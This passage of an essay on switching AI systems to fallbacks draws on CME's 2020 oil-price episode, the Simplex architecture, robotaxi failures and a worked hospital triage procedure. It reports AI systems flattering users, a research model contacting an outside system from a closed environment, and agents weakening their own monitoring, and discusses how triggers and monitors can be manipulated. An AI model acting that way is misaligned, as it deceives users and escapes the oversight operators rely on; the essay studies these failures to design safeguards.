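A switch for the whole system should respond to the number of alarms instead. At a million requests a day, the detector raises about 456 alarms in an average hour. If the share of out-of-range requests rises from 0.1% to 1%, it raises about 808. An operator could set the trigger at 550 alarms an hour, which chance alone would almost never produce if traffic were steady. Real traffic varies with the time of day, so the trigger would have to vary too.

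A count like this detects a change in the users or the world, but not a single unusual request on an otherwise normal day. Random checks would usually miss such a request too, because a sample of 100 requests a day would include an out-of-range one only about once every ten days.

Combining two detectors helps if their errors are unrelated. If a second detector with the same accuracy examined the 10,940 flagged requests, about 1,002 would remain flagged, 90% of them correctly. In practice, both detectors are likely to flag the same odd but harmless requests, so the improvement will be smaller. Requiring both to agree also raises the number of missed cases from 50 to about 97.

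### Failures inside the range

Recent results for language models cast doubt on the assumption behind all of this, that a system works inside its range and may fail outside it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that most people find easy. In one, the model is shown several coffee mugs and must count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. The tasks come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try and reached 100% when allowed several tries. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

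The Google researchers wrote new tasks and kept only those that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. The results therefore overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, but they are better evidence about the pattern of failure. The models could solve these tasks, but not every time, and the gap between what they could solve and what they solved reliably was much larger for weaker models. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

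Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer tasks. They ran each task five times, with randomness set as low as the models allowed, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Many models were also sensitive to how the researchers phrased an instruction, although most coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

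This means that a system can fail on some inputs inside its validated range. A test that tries each task once may give the system a score of 97% and miss these failures. A distance detector gives no warning, because the variant that fails is very close to the one that passed. Black 76 had no failures of this kind, because it always gave the same answer to the same inputs and its errors grew steadily as the price approached zero.

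### Defining a range for a general-purpose model

Nobody can write an operational design domain that covers everything a general-purpose model might do. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes adapting the concept to such models. It points out that most audits examine a system's general properties without considering where it will operate. Its scheme starts with the application, since the same model may be harmless in one use and dangerous in another.

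An operator can define the validated range for a particular deployment. For example, the operator of a model that answers customers' questions about electricity bills might limit it to messages in English, under 500 words, about twelve named tariffs. Software can count the words exactly and identify the language reliably, but deciding whether a message concerns one of the twelve tariffs requires another model, which can raise false alarms.

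The validated range should also cover the system's own parts. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists model updates and changes in the documents a model uses among the reasons a deployed system's behavior may change. If the operator tested one version of the model with one set of instructions and tools, replacing any of them takes the system outside its validated range, even if the customers stay the same. The operator can use a version log to detect such a change immediately and with practically no false alarms, provided the supplier announces its updates.

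Inside these limits, the operator still needs evidence that the model works. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, provided later requests are of the same kind. A rate just below 0.1% would still mean almost 1,000 errors in a million requests. The result on consistency suggests repeating and rewording each test, which multiplies the number of tests to run.

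The amount of evidence needed depends on what the system may do without a person's approval. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works alone. An operator can account for this by defining the validated range to limit actions as well as inputs. The billing model could be allowed to explain any charge but need approval for a refund above $200. Software can enforce that limit without judging whether the customer's message was unusual, although the limit would not stop many wrong refunds of $150.

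## What can an AI system fall back to, and how have such fallbacks performed?

When an operator decides that a system has left its validated range, it needs a fallback. CME had a good one in the Bachelier model. An AI operator usually has to choose between an older model, a weaker model, a person and no service at all. Control software engineers have faced similar choices for decades, and one of their designs closely resembles CME's plan.

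### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for machines whose best control software is too complicated to verify. To sort a list on the same principle, a program can use a fast, complicated method, check whether the result is in order, and redo the job with a slow, proven method if it isn't. A machine often can't check a steering command this way, because nobody can tell whether the command was right until the machine has moved, so Simplex checks whether the machine is still in a state from which simple software could keep it safe.

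*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three parts of the Simplex design. An advanced controller, which may be complex, adaptive and unverified, normally runs the machine. A baseline controller guarantees safety but may perform less well. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the baseline controller if the advanced one might do something unsafe, then switches back when the machine is safe and stable.

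*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the condition for switching to the baseline controller. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. The recoverable states, R, are a smaller set of admissible states such that if the baseline controller takes over in R, the system stays in R. The module has to switch while the system is still in R. Outside R, the system may still be in an admissible state, but the baseline controller can no longer guarantee that it will remain in one.

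Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall at its top speed of 4 metres a second, and its baseline controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared. Stopping from speed v with braking b takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the robot needs 16/4, or 4 metres, to stop from top speed. R therefore contains every combination of distance d and speed v for which d ≥ v²/(2b). If the robot is still at top speed 3 metres from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't avoid a collision.

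The module also has to allow for the time between its checks. A common method is to shrink R by a margin based on the fastest possible change in the state and the length of a time step. If the module checks every tenth of a second, the robot can travel 0.4 metres between checks, so the module should switch at 4.4 metres. If it measures 4.41 metres and lets the robot continue, it measures 4.01 metres at the next check and switches, and the robot stops a centimetre from the wall.

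Like the robot's 4.4 metres, CME's $8 threshold provided a margin, so that the switch would happen before the price reached zero. But unlike the robot's speed, the speed at which the oil price can fall has no maximum. The May contract fell by $55.90 between two of CME's daily checks. A margin based on that fall would have put the threshold at about $56, close to the average oil price in 2019, so CME would have been using the Bachelier model for much of an ordinary year.

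CME's fallback depended less on timing than a brake does, because the Bachelier model works at any price and can take over even after a late switch. But if the delay leaves margin too low, the clearing house can't collect the shortfall from a member that has already failed.

How late a module can safely switch depends on how well engineers know what the fallback can do. If they can only estimate the recoverable region R roughly, they have to switch early and give up performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) reviews ways around this. Some designs extend the known region while the machine is running. Others check a planned series of commands and use a stored safe one if the check takes too long. Some have several layers of fallback. Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid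 Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

### Runtime assurance and the minimal risk condition

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. ASTM F3269, an industry standard from 2017, covers aircraft functions that are too complex to certify in the usual way. It describes how to keep their behavior within limits by adding monitors and simpler backups. One runtime assurance system, Auto GCAS, prevents F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a single predefined maneuver in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. Engineers can test one maneuver thoroughly, and it suits almost every case where the system must act.

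Engineers disagree about how much they need to know about the backup. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school strictly verifies the backup, the monitor and the switching logic so that it can use an advanced controller that nobody could certify. Another makes no assumptions about whether the backup is safe. Strict verification works for a manoeuvre as simple as pulling up, but it is much harder when the backup is another language model.

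Self-driving vehicles usually fall back to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Under the levels of driving automation defined by the engineering body SAE International, a person in a level 3 car must be ready to take over when the system signals, while a level 4 car must reach the minimal risk condition without help.

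Whether stopping is safe depends on where and when the system does it. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. The fallback worked as programmed, but the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which pulling over would have been reasonable.

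### What can an AI product fall back to?

| Fallback | Where it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | A faulty update | Its old faults return, and it is no better prepared for a change in the world |
| Simpler or weaker model | Requests within its abilities | Worse answers, and possibly the same mistakes |
| Person | Rare or difficult cases | Delay, limited capacity and fading skill |
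| Refusal | Requests that can wait | The user gets no help |
| Full stop | A system that is dangerous to run at all | Everyone loses the service |

The right fallback depends on the fault. If parliament changes the tax rate, an earlier version of a tax model gives the same outdated answer as the current one, so the operator needs to pass the question to a person or have the system refuse to answer. If a new version has started to flatter its users, returning to the earlier version may be enough.

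Refusing to answer and stopping completely are the easiest fallbacks to verify, but they are safe only if doing nothing is safe. They are usually safe for a system that explains electricity bills, because the customer can wait a day, but not for software that controls a hospital ventilator.

Like a robot that needs distance to brake, an agent can't always stop safely right away. If it stops halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another, some records may end up in both and others in neither. An operator can make recovery possible by having the agent work on a copy until the task is finished. Some actions, such as sending an email or a payment, can't be reversed, so the check has to come first.

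### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, with the one before it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

1. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.
2. It monitored early use for two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic: it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.
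3. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem quickly.
4. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to the earlier version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

The fallback worked well. OpenAI knew how the earlier version behaved because it had already served the same users, and the change of instructions limited the harm while the slower replacement was under way. An operator of a critical service could likewise prepare a crude measure that takes effect within minutes and a better one that takes a day.

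OpenAI was late to use this fallback because it had no trigger for this fault. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided whether to release the update measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to let such impressions block a release even when the measurements look good, which leaves room for judgement, as CME's band between $8 and $11 did.

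This was a fault in ordinary use, not misuse or an escape from containment. It fits the idea of a validated range fairly well, because the update changed the system in a way the tests didn't cover. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, so users who saw a difference had no announcement to check it against.

### Fable 5 sends some requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a fallback for individual requests. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, examined each request. If they flagged it as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. It deliberately made the classifiers cautious, so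 they flagged some harmless requests, but the switch occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

This shows that an operator can divert individual requests on a large scale without interrupting everyone else. But Anthropic was trying to prevent misuse, and it chose Opus 4.8 because a weaker model would give an attacker less help. An operator whose system has left its validated range needs a fallback that is more dependable than the standard model on the flagged requests, and a weaker model may well be less dependable on them.

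Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current fallback arrangements. The user sees a notice of the change and a label showing which model answered. The checks cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so material the user didn't type can trigger a switch. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. There is no fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

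Companies that build on Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the standard success code (200) and a reason for stopping. A program that checks only the code could treat the blocked request as complete. Interactive Brokers had similar trouble in April 2020, when its software wasn't ready for a change that CME had announced.

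One of the original safeguards made Fable 5 give less effective help with requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user or switching models. Willison (2026) quotes this policy from the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 June that Anthropic had reversed the policy after a backlash that began within hours of the release. These requests now fall back visibly to another model, Opus 5.

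A hidden switch does harm even if there is a good reason for it. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the task was too hard, the question was badly worded or the operator intervened. Hidden switches also make models harder to test. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test requests or sent them to Opus 4.8, and even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. The resulting scores reflect a mixture of two models that changes whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers.

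On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 following a US export-control directive. The model has since returned, but its built-in fallback could not help customers during the suspension. A hospital or bank that depended on Fable 5 would have needed its own arrangement to use another model.

### Pauses and halts at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped models or training several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the case closest to leaving a validated range. During limited use by staff, a model that could work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it after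 a false alarm.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The model doesn't behave identically each time, so a small set of replays is modest evidence. In July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. OpenAI worked out its requirements for restoring access only after the pause began.

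In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in development, partly because of a published threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had determined that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its internal policy committed it to pausing development. OpenAI said that a separate security incident had underlined the urgency. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* refers more cautiously to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold.

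Like CME, OpenAI had written down in advance what it would do once a threshold was reached. But anyone could look up the price of oil, while outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's judgment of whether Astra had reached the threshold. The pause also concerned what people could do with a very capable model, not whether the model still worked as tested.

OpenAI paused training from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had contacted an outside system from an environment that should have been closed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

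OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers the pause and the controls now in place, including a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. With that system, the September run could have ended within about 19 minutes if the person who acknowledged the alert had ordered a stop at once. Detecting the problem would have taken most of that time.

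OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a monitoring system that covers research work and stops the models' output if the monitor itself fails. That is a sensible default for research, where an unnecessary stop mainly wastes time and money. The same default could be dangerous in a system that helps run a power grid, because a fault in the monitor would shut down equipment that was working properly.

OpenAI said that it would resume training only after validating its fixes and finishing further adversarial tests, and that it would not resume training the model involved. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This comes close to a general return condition, although OpenAI presented its guidelines as an early version.

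### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. It affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed several driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

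The cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

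Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. They normally receive five a minute, and no car waits long. If a power cut raises that to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes.

The staff answer each request as well as they did the day before. The operator had tested the fallback for one car at a time, but should also have validated it for the number of cars that might need it at once. Doubling the staff would handle this power cut, but the extra staff would have almost nothing to do on other days.

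Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the remote service treats each car separately. The power cut that made the cars fall back on remote help had also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car that loses its connection can't ask for help.

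Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests to staff, but it also removes some human checks. Whether the change is safe depends on how often staff had disagreed with what a car was about to do. Waymo did not publish that figure or the number of cars that stalled.

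Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than the outage because roads could be blocked and emergency vehicles would need the space a stopped robotaxi occupied.

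### Faults that reach the fallback

Simplex protects a machine from errors in the advanced controller, but *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee fails if a fault in the operating system crashes the baseline controller or the decision module. One remedy is to put both of these parts on a different chip from the advanced controller, as *S3A* (2012) does. S3A is meant to protect the machine if malware infects the advanced controller, so its decision module also monitors the computer for unusual activity.

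Physical damage is harder to isolate. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, warns that it can change how a machine responds, so that a fallback designed for the undamaged machine no longer works. If the warehouse robot's brakes wear down to half their strength, it needs 8 metres to stop instead of 4. The module would still switch 4.4 metres from the wall, as designed, and the robot would hit the wall at about 2.7 metres a second.

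A weaker language model from the same supplier, used as a fallback, has weaknesses similar to the main model's. It was probably trained on much of the same data and may run in the same data centres behind the same login system. A model from another company avoids some of this overlap, but the operator has to test it separately and retest it as its supplier changes it.

### People who no longer practise

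A person is a poor fallback without recent practice. As an automatic system improves, people take over less often and in harder cases. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, which they had not trained to do. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

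Operators can keep people in practice by giving them some ordinary work. A company that receives 5,000 requests a day could send 100 of them, chosen at random, to its staff. At two minutes each, these requests would take a little over three hours of staff time a day. The company would also get a sample of human answers to compare with the model's.

### Switching too often

A system can switch back and forth between its main model and its fallback if the alarm count stays near the threshold. In the earlier example, alarms usually averaged 456 an hour, and the operator switched the whole system to its fallback at 550. Suppose the users change slightly and the average settles at 540. Chance alone would then push the count above 550 in about a third of hours. If the operator also used 550 as the threshold for switching back, the system would change models about ten times a day.

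Each change can itself cause damage. A model that takes over mid-task may lack a record of the previous model's commitments to a customer or the steps it had completed. CME's switch caused a comparable problem because it changed firms' hedge ratios overnight.

The remedy is to set separate thresholds for switching to the fallback and for switching back, as SEBI requires for margin methods in India. The operator could switch to the fallback at 550 alarms an hour and return only after three consecutive hours below 500. With an average of 540 alarms an hour, three such hours in a row would almost never occur, so the system would stay on its fallback. Once the average dropped to 456, the system would usually meet the condition for returning within a few hours.

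After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user selects Fable again. It may then fall back a second time if it still contains the message that caused the switch, so Anthropic suggests editing that message before reselecting Fable.

A wide gap between the thresholds may also keep the operator on an inferior fallback long after the danger has passed. The right width depends on whether switching back too early is worse than switching back too late. CME could tolerate a few extra weeks on the Bachelier model, but a hospital that relies on tired staff as its fallback can't wait nearly as long.

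## Could a published switching procedure govern AI systems?

The argument for copying CME's plan has five premises:

1. The operator can foresee how the system is likely to fail.
2. It can measure something that gives warning of the failure.
3. It has a fallback that it has tested.
4. Someone has the authority to switch.
5. The people who depend on the system can prepare.

If all five hold, the operator can publish in advance when it will switch, what it will switch to and how it will return. They held fairly well for CME in April 2020. They can also hold for a narrow AI system, such as a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency or scores loan applicants. They hold only in part for a general-purpose model, which thousands of companies use for different tasks.

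### The premises one by one

CME could tell without predicting the oil crash that its formula would fail at prices of zero or below, because the formula needed the logarithm of the price. Nobody can work out a triage model's limits from its design in this way. A hospital can list conditions that the tests left out, such as child patients or a new infection, but it can't work out which of them will cause errors. The developer of a general-purpose model has a much longer list to make and will miss some conditions. OpenAI, for example, released its GPT-4o update without a test for flattery.

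To know when to trigger the switch, a hospital can ask nurses to rate some patients without seeing the model's answer, which reveals mistakes the same day. A lender has to wait longer, because a borrower may take a year or more to default. The lender could track missed first payments, which show up within weeks, but would overlook borrowers who get into trouble later. A general-purpose model has no single measure of error that covers tax questions, programming and small talk.

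AI systems built for one task usually have a fallback already. Nurses ranked patients before hospitals bought models to do it, and many lenders still have an older scorecard that gives applicants points for income and past repayments. The operator can test either fallback on the same cases as the model. No substitute matches a general-purpose model on everything, so each customer would have to test the alternatives on its own work.

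A hospital's medical director can order a switch, but authority over a general-purpose model is divided. The developer can withdraw the model from everyone, but only the customer knows which uses it has validated. Governments also intervene. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, until the administration cleared a broad launch in July 2026. In June, Anthropic had suspended Fable 5, which customers were already using, after an export-control directive. Neither decision depended on whether the model still worked as tested.

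A hospital can prepare by putting extra nurses on call because it knows its staff, whereas a developer knows its paying customers but not the patients, borrowers or pupils who depend on those customers. Notice alone isn't enough even for professionals, since Interactive Brokers had read CME's notices and still wasn't ready.

### A procedure for a triage model

The following procedure is for an invented hospital where 400 adults a day come to the emergency department. A model sorts them into five levels of urgency. A "serious disagreement" means the model places a patient at least two levels below a nurse's rating. This happened to 2 patients in 100 during validation.

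| Part | The hospital's rule | CME's plan of April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Validated range | Version 4 of the model, adults, the current intake form. Any change to these means a switch until the hospital has retested | Not stated |
| Measured quantity | Serious disagreements among 100 randomly chosen patients a day, whom nurses rate without seeing the model's answer | Settlement price of the futures |
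| Discretionary threshold | 6 or 7 in a day. The duty director decides within an hour and records the reason | $8 to $11 for WTI, with no account of how CME would decide |
| Mandatory threshold | 8 in a day, or a second day with at least 6 within five days | Below $8 for WTI |
| Timing | Software updates the count after every check and totals it at midnight. A mandatory switch follows within an hour | One check a day |
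| Scope | Triage of all adults. The hospital's other models keep running | WTI and "related" crude options, with no list |
| Notice | A message to staff and ambulance crews at once. The switch never waits for the notice period | One day, which was hard to reconcile with the starting date |
| Recovery before the switch | The switch goes ahead | Not covered |
| Fallback | Nurses rate every patient on the same five-level scale | Bachelier model |
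| User tests | One afternoon a month without the model. Each shift leader confirms that the shift can cope | Optional, with no results requested |
| Return condition | Serious disagreements in at most 2.5% of patients over seven days, a written explanation of the cause, and a day's notice | None |
| Review | A public report within 60 days, covering any harm to patients | None promised |

The thresholds come from a short calculation that the hospital would publish with them. If the model works as it did in validation, the chance of k or more serious disagreements among 100 patients is the sum of C(100, j) × 0.02ʲ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ for j from k to 100, where C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose j patients out of 100. For k = 6 the chance is 1.5%, so the director would have to make a decision about once every two months because of chance alone. For k = 8 it is 0.09%, which would cause a false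 switch about once every three years. The rule about a second day would add another false switch roughly every three years.

A running count also adds no false alarms, because the day's total can only go up. Any day that reaches 8 by lunchtime would still be at 8 or more at midnight, so the hospital gets the same alarm sooner.

If a rating takes four minutes, the daily checks use nearly seven hours of nurses' time. That is a lot of time, but it keeps the nurses in practice for the day they have to rate every patient. Rating the other 300 would take another 20 hours a day, and the hospital has to know in advance where those hours will come from.

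The count measures disagreement between the model and the nurses, who also make mistakes. If a new group of nurses rates patients more cautiously, the count rises even though the model hasn't changed. The review should therefore compare both sets of ratings with patients' outcomes, such as how many needed intensive care within a day, although these outcomes are known too late to serve as the trigger.

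### An invented month

Suppose the hospital validated its model on patients who came between October and April. A heat wave begins on day 11 of a summer month, and the model tends to rank confused, dehydrated older people as able to wait.

| Days | Who ranks the patients | Patients compared per day | Serious disagreements each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Model | 100 | 2, 1, 3, 2, 0, 4, 2, 1, 3, 2 |
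| 11–13 | Model | 100 | 3, 6, 4 |
| 14 | Model until 2 p.m. | 52 by 1 p.m. | 6 by 1 p.m. |
| 15–19 | Nurses | 400 | 46, 51, 44, 39, 22 |
| 20–27 | Nurses | 400 | 12, 9, 7, 10, 6, 8, 9, 7 |
| 28–30 | Model | 100 | 2, 3, 1 |

The sixth disagreement occurs at 9 p.m. on day 12. The duty director keeps using the model, notes that chance alone produces such a day every two months, and puts four more nurses on call. The decision is defensible given only that day's figures.

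On day 14 the sixth disagreement comes at 1 p.m., after 52 checks. It is the second such day within five days, so the director no longer has a choice, and nurses take over at 2 p.m. If the hospital had counted disagreements only at midnight, the model would have ranked perhaps 200 more patients, 150 of them without a nurse's check. At that day's rate of 6 in 52, about 17 of those 150 would have waited much longer than they should.

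The model keeps running in the background while nurses rate every patient. This gives the hospital 400 comparisons a day instead of 100, so it has much better evidence for deciding when to return to the model than it had for switching away from it. The hot weather ends on day 19. From day 19 to day 25 there are 74 serious disagreements among 2,800 patients, or 2.6%, which is just over the limit. From day 20 to day 26 there are 61, or 2.2%, which is below it. The hospital gives notice on day 27 and goes back to the model at 7 a.m. on day 28. A model working as it did in validation would pass this seven-day test about 97% of the time, and one with twice as many serious disagreements would almost never pass.

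The fallback has required about 270 extra hours of nursing. The weather has changed, but the model is no better than before. This is why the return condition requires an explanation as well as a low count. The hospital adds heat to its written limits, and nurses will take over on any day with a forecast above 32°C. A forecast gives a day's warning, and nobody in the building can influence it.

This example favors the procedure because the heat affects many patients at once. A fault that affects one patient in a thousand would rarely trigger a switch. The hospital would have to find it in other ways, such as by reviewing complaints and patients' later outcomes.

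### Objections

The hospital example shows that a narrow AI system can have a single number that works well enough as a trigger, which answers the most obvious objection for such systems, that they have nothing like the oil price. For a broader system, the operator can use several numbers, but their false alarms add up. Twenty unrelated triggers, each with one false alarm in 1,000 days, together produce one about every 50 days. An operator can accept that if the fallback adds little work, but probably not if it requires 20 extra hours of nursing a day for at least a week.

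A trigger based on results doesn't depend on the cause of a failure, so it can catch failures nobody thought of, such as the one caused by heat in the invented hospital. This answers another objection critics may raise, that a plan covers only foreseen failures while serious ones tend to be surprises. The trigger does need someone to check the results quickly. Where nobody can, the best remaining protection is a clause that lets a named person switch without any threshold and explain afterwards.

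Published triggers invite manipulation, and this is a harder problem for AI than it was for CME. Pushing a futures contract below $8 by trading takes a great deal of money, while sending odd requests to a chatbot costs almost nothing. In the earlier example, the trigger was 550 alarms an hour and the average was 456, so an attacker could force the switch by adding about 100 strange requests an hour to some 42,000 genuine ones. The operator can limit how much any one account adds to the count. It can also disclose the exact threshold only to its customers and regulators, but then outsiders can't check whether it switched when it said it would.

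People inside the organisation can also manipulate the numbers. A supplier might train its triage model to copy the nurses' ratings, including their mistakes, which lowers the count without helping patients. Unlike a price, an AI agent can act to avoid a switch, and some agents have weakened their own monitoring. The count and the switch should therefore run on systems the agent can't access.

CME had less commercial reason to resist switching, because it lost little business by doing so. A company that replaces its best model with a weaker one risks losing customers to a competitor, so it will be tempted to explain away every day in the discretionary band. The mandatory threshold and the rule that a second doubtful day triggers a switch exist for this reason. It also helps if the customer decides when to switch, because the hospital loses only the nurses' time when its supplier's model is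 idle.

If a developer finds a fault in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it can publish a warning but can't recall the copies or switch them off. This matters less for a hospital, because the hospital controls its own switching procedure and can use it on any model it runs. A downloaded model also has an advantage for the hospital, because the supplier can't change or withdraw the validated version overnight. A switching procedure won't stop people who want to misuse a model, because they won't adopt it.

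The last difficulty is that AI has no equivalent of a clearing house. CME's single decision applied to every firm with WTI options, whereas separate hospitals using the same triage model would each have to find a fault independently. If the rate of serious disagreement doubled from 2% to 4%, a hospital with 100 checks a day would see 6 or more serious disagreements on about one day in five. Twenty such hospitals that pooled their checks would expect 80 a day instead of 40, an increase far larger than chance would explain. A supplier or health authority could collect these counts without having the power to switch anything off.

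Pooling can also overload the fallback. If all twenty hospitals switch on the same afternoon, they may call the same agency for nurses, much as Waymo's cars all sent requests for remote help during the San Francisco power cut. A shared trigger therefore needs a fallback with enough capacity for everyone who switches at once.

### What the EU requires

Existing law covers parts of such a procedure. The EU's AI Act classes both emergency triage systems and most models that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and several of its articles bear on switching:

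- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people in charge intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.
- Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, so they are an option.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to monitor it, and to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.
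- Articles 72 and 73 require the provider to collect data on performance throughout the system's life and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Medical devices and some financial firms have narrower reporting duties here because other rules already cover them.

Article 26 of the Act therefore contains a trigger but no numerical threshold. A hospital could comply by writing down the thresholds above or by relying on a manager's impression. The hospital must be able to stop the system safely, but no article clearly requires a tested replacement or a condition for restarting the system.

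None of these duties binds the invented hospital yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and triage apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed these dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, has appeared, so no official standard yet defines how good a fail-safe plan must be.

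Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement has mainly given the EU more time. On that view, a detailed switching rule would add to the burden. But the invented procedure fits on a page, and most of the work it requires is checks by nurses that a careful hospital would want anyway.

### US frameworks and bills

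In its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that perform inconsistently with their intended use, and to assign responsibility for doing so. NIST also asks them to show that a system can fail safely, particularly beyond the limits of its knowledge. The framework covers authority and fallback better than most laws do, but each organisation must choose its own thresholds.

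The large developers' safety frameworks contain thresholds, mostly for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards or pause, as OpenAI did in August. These thresholds would not help a hospital whose triage model has started to fail in hot weather.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates agreed since. By 31 December the companies are to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies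 also aim to hold a board committee review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies could write triggers and fallbacks into their standards, but they haven't committed to either.

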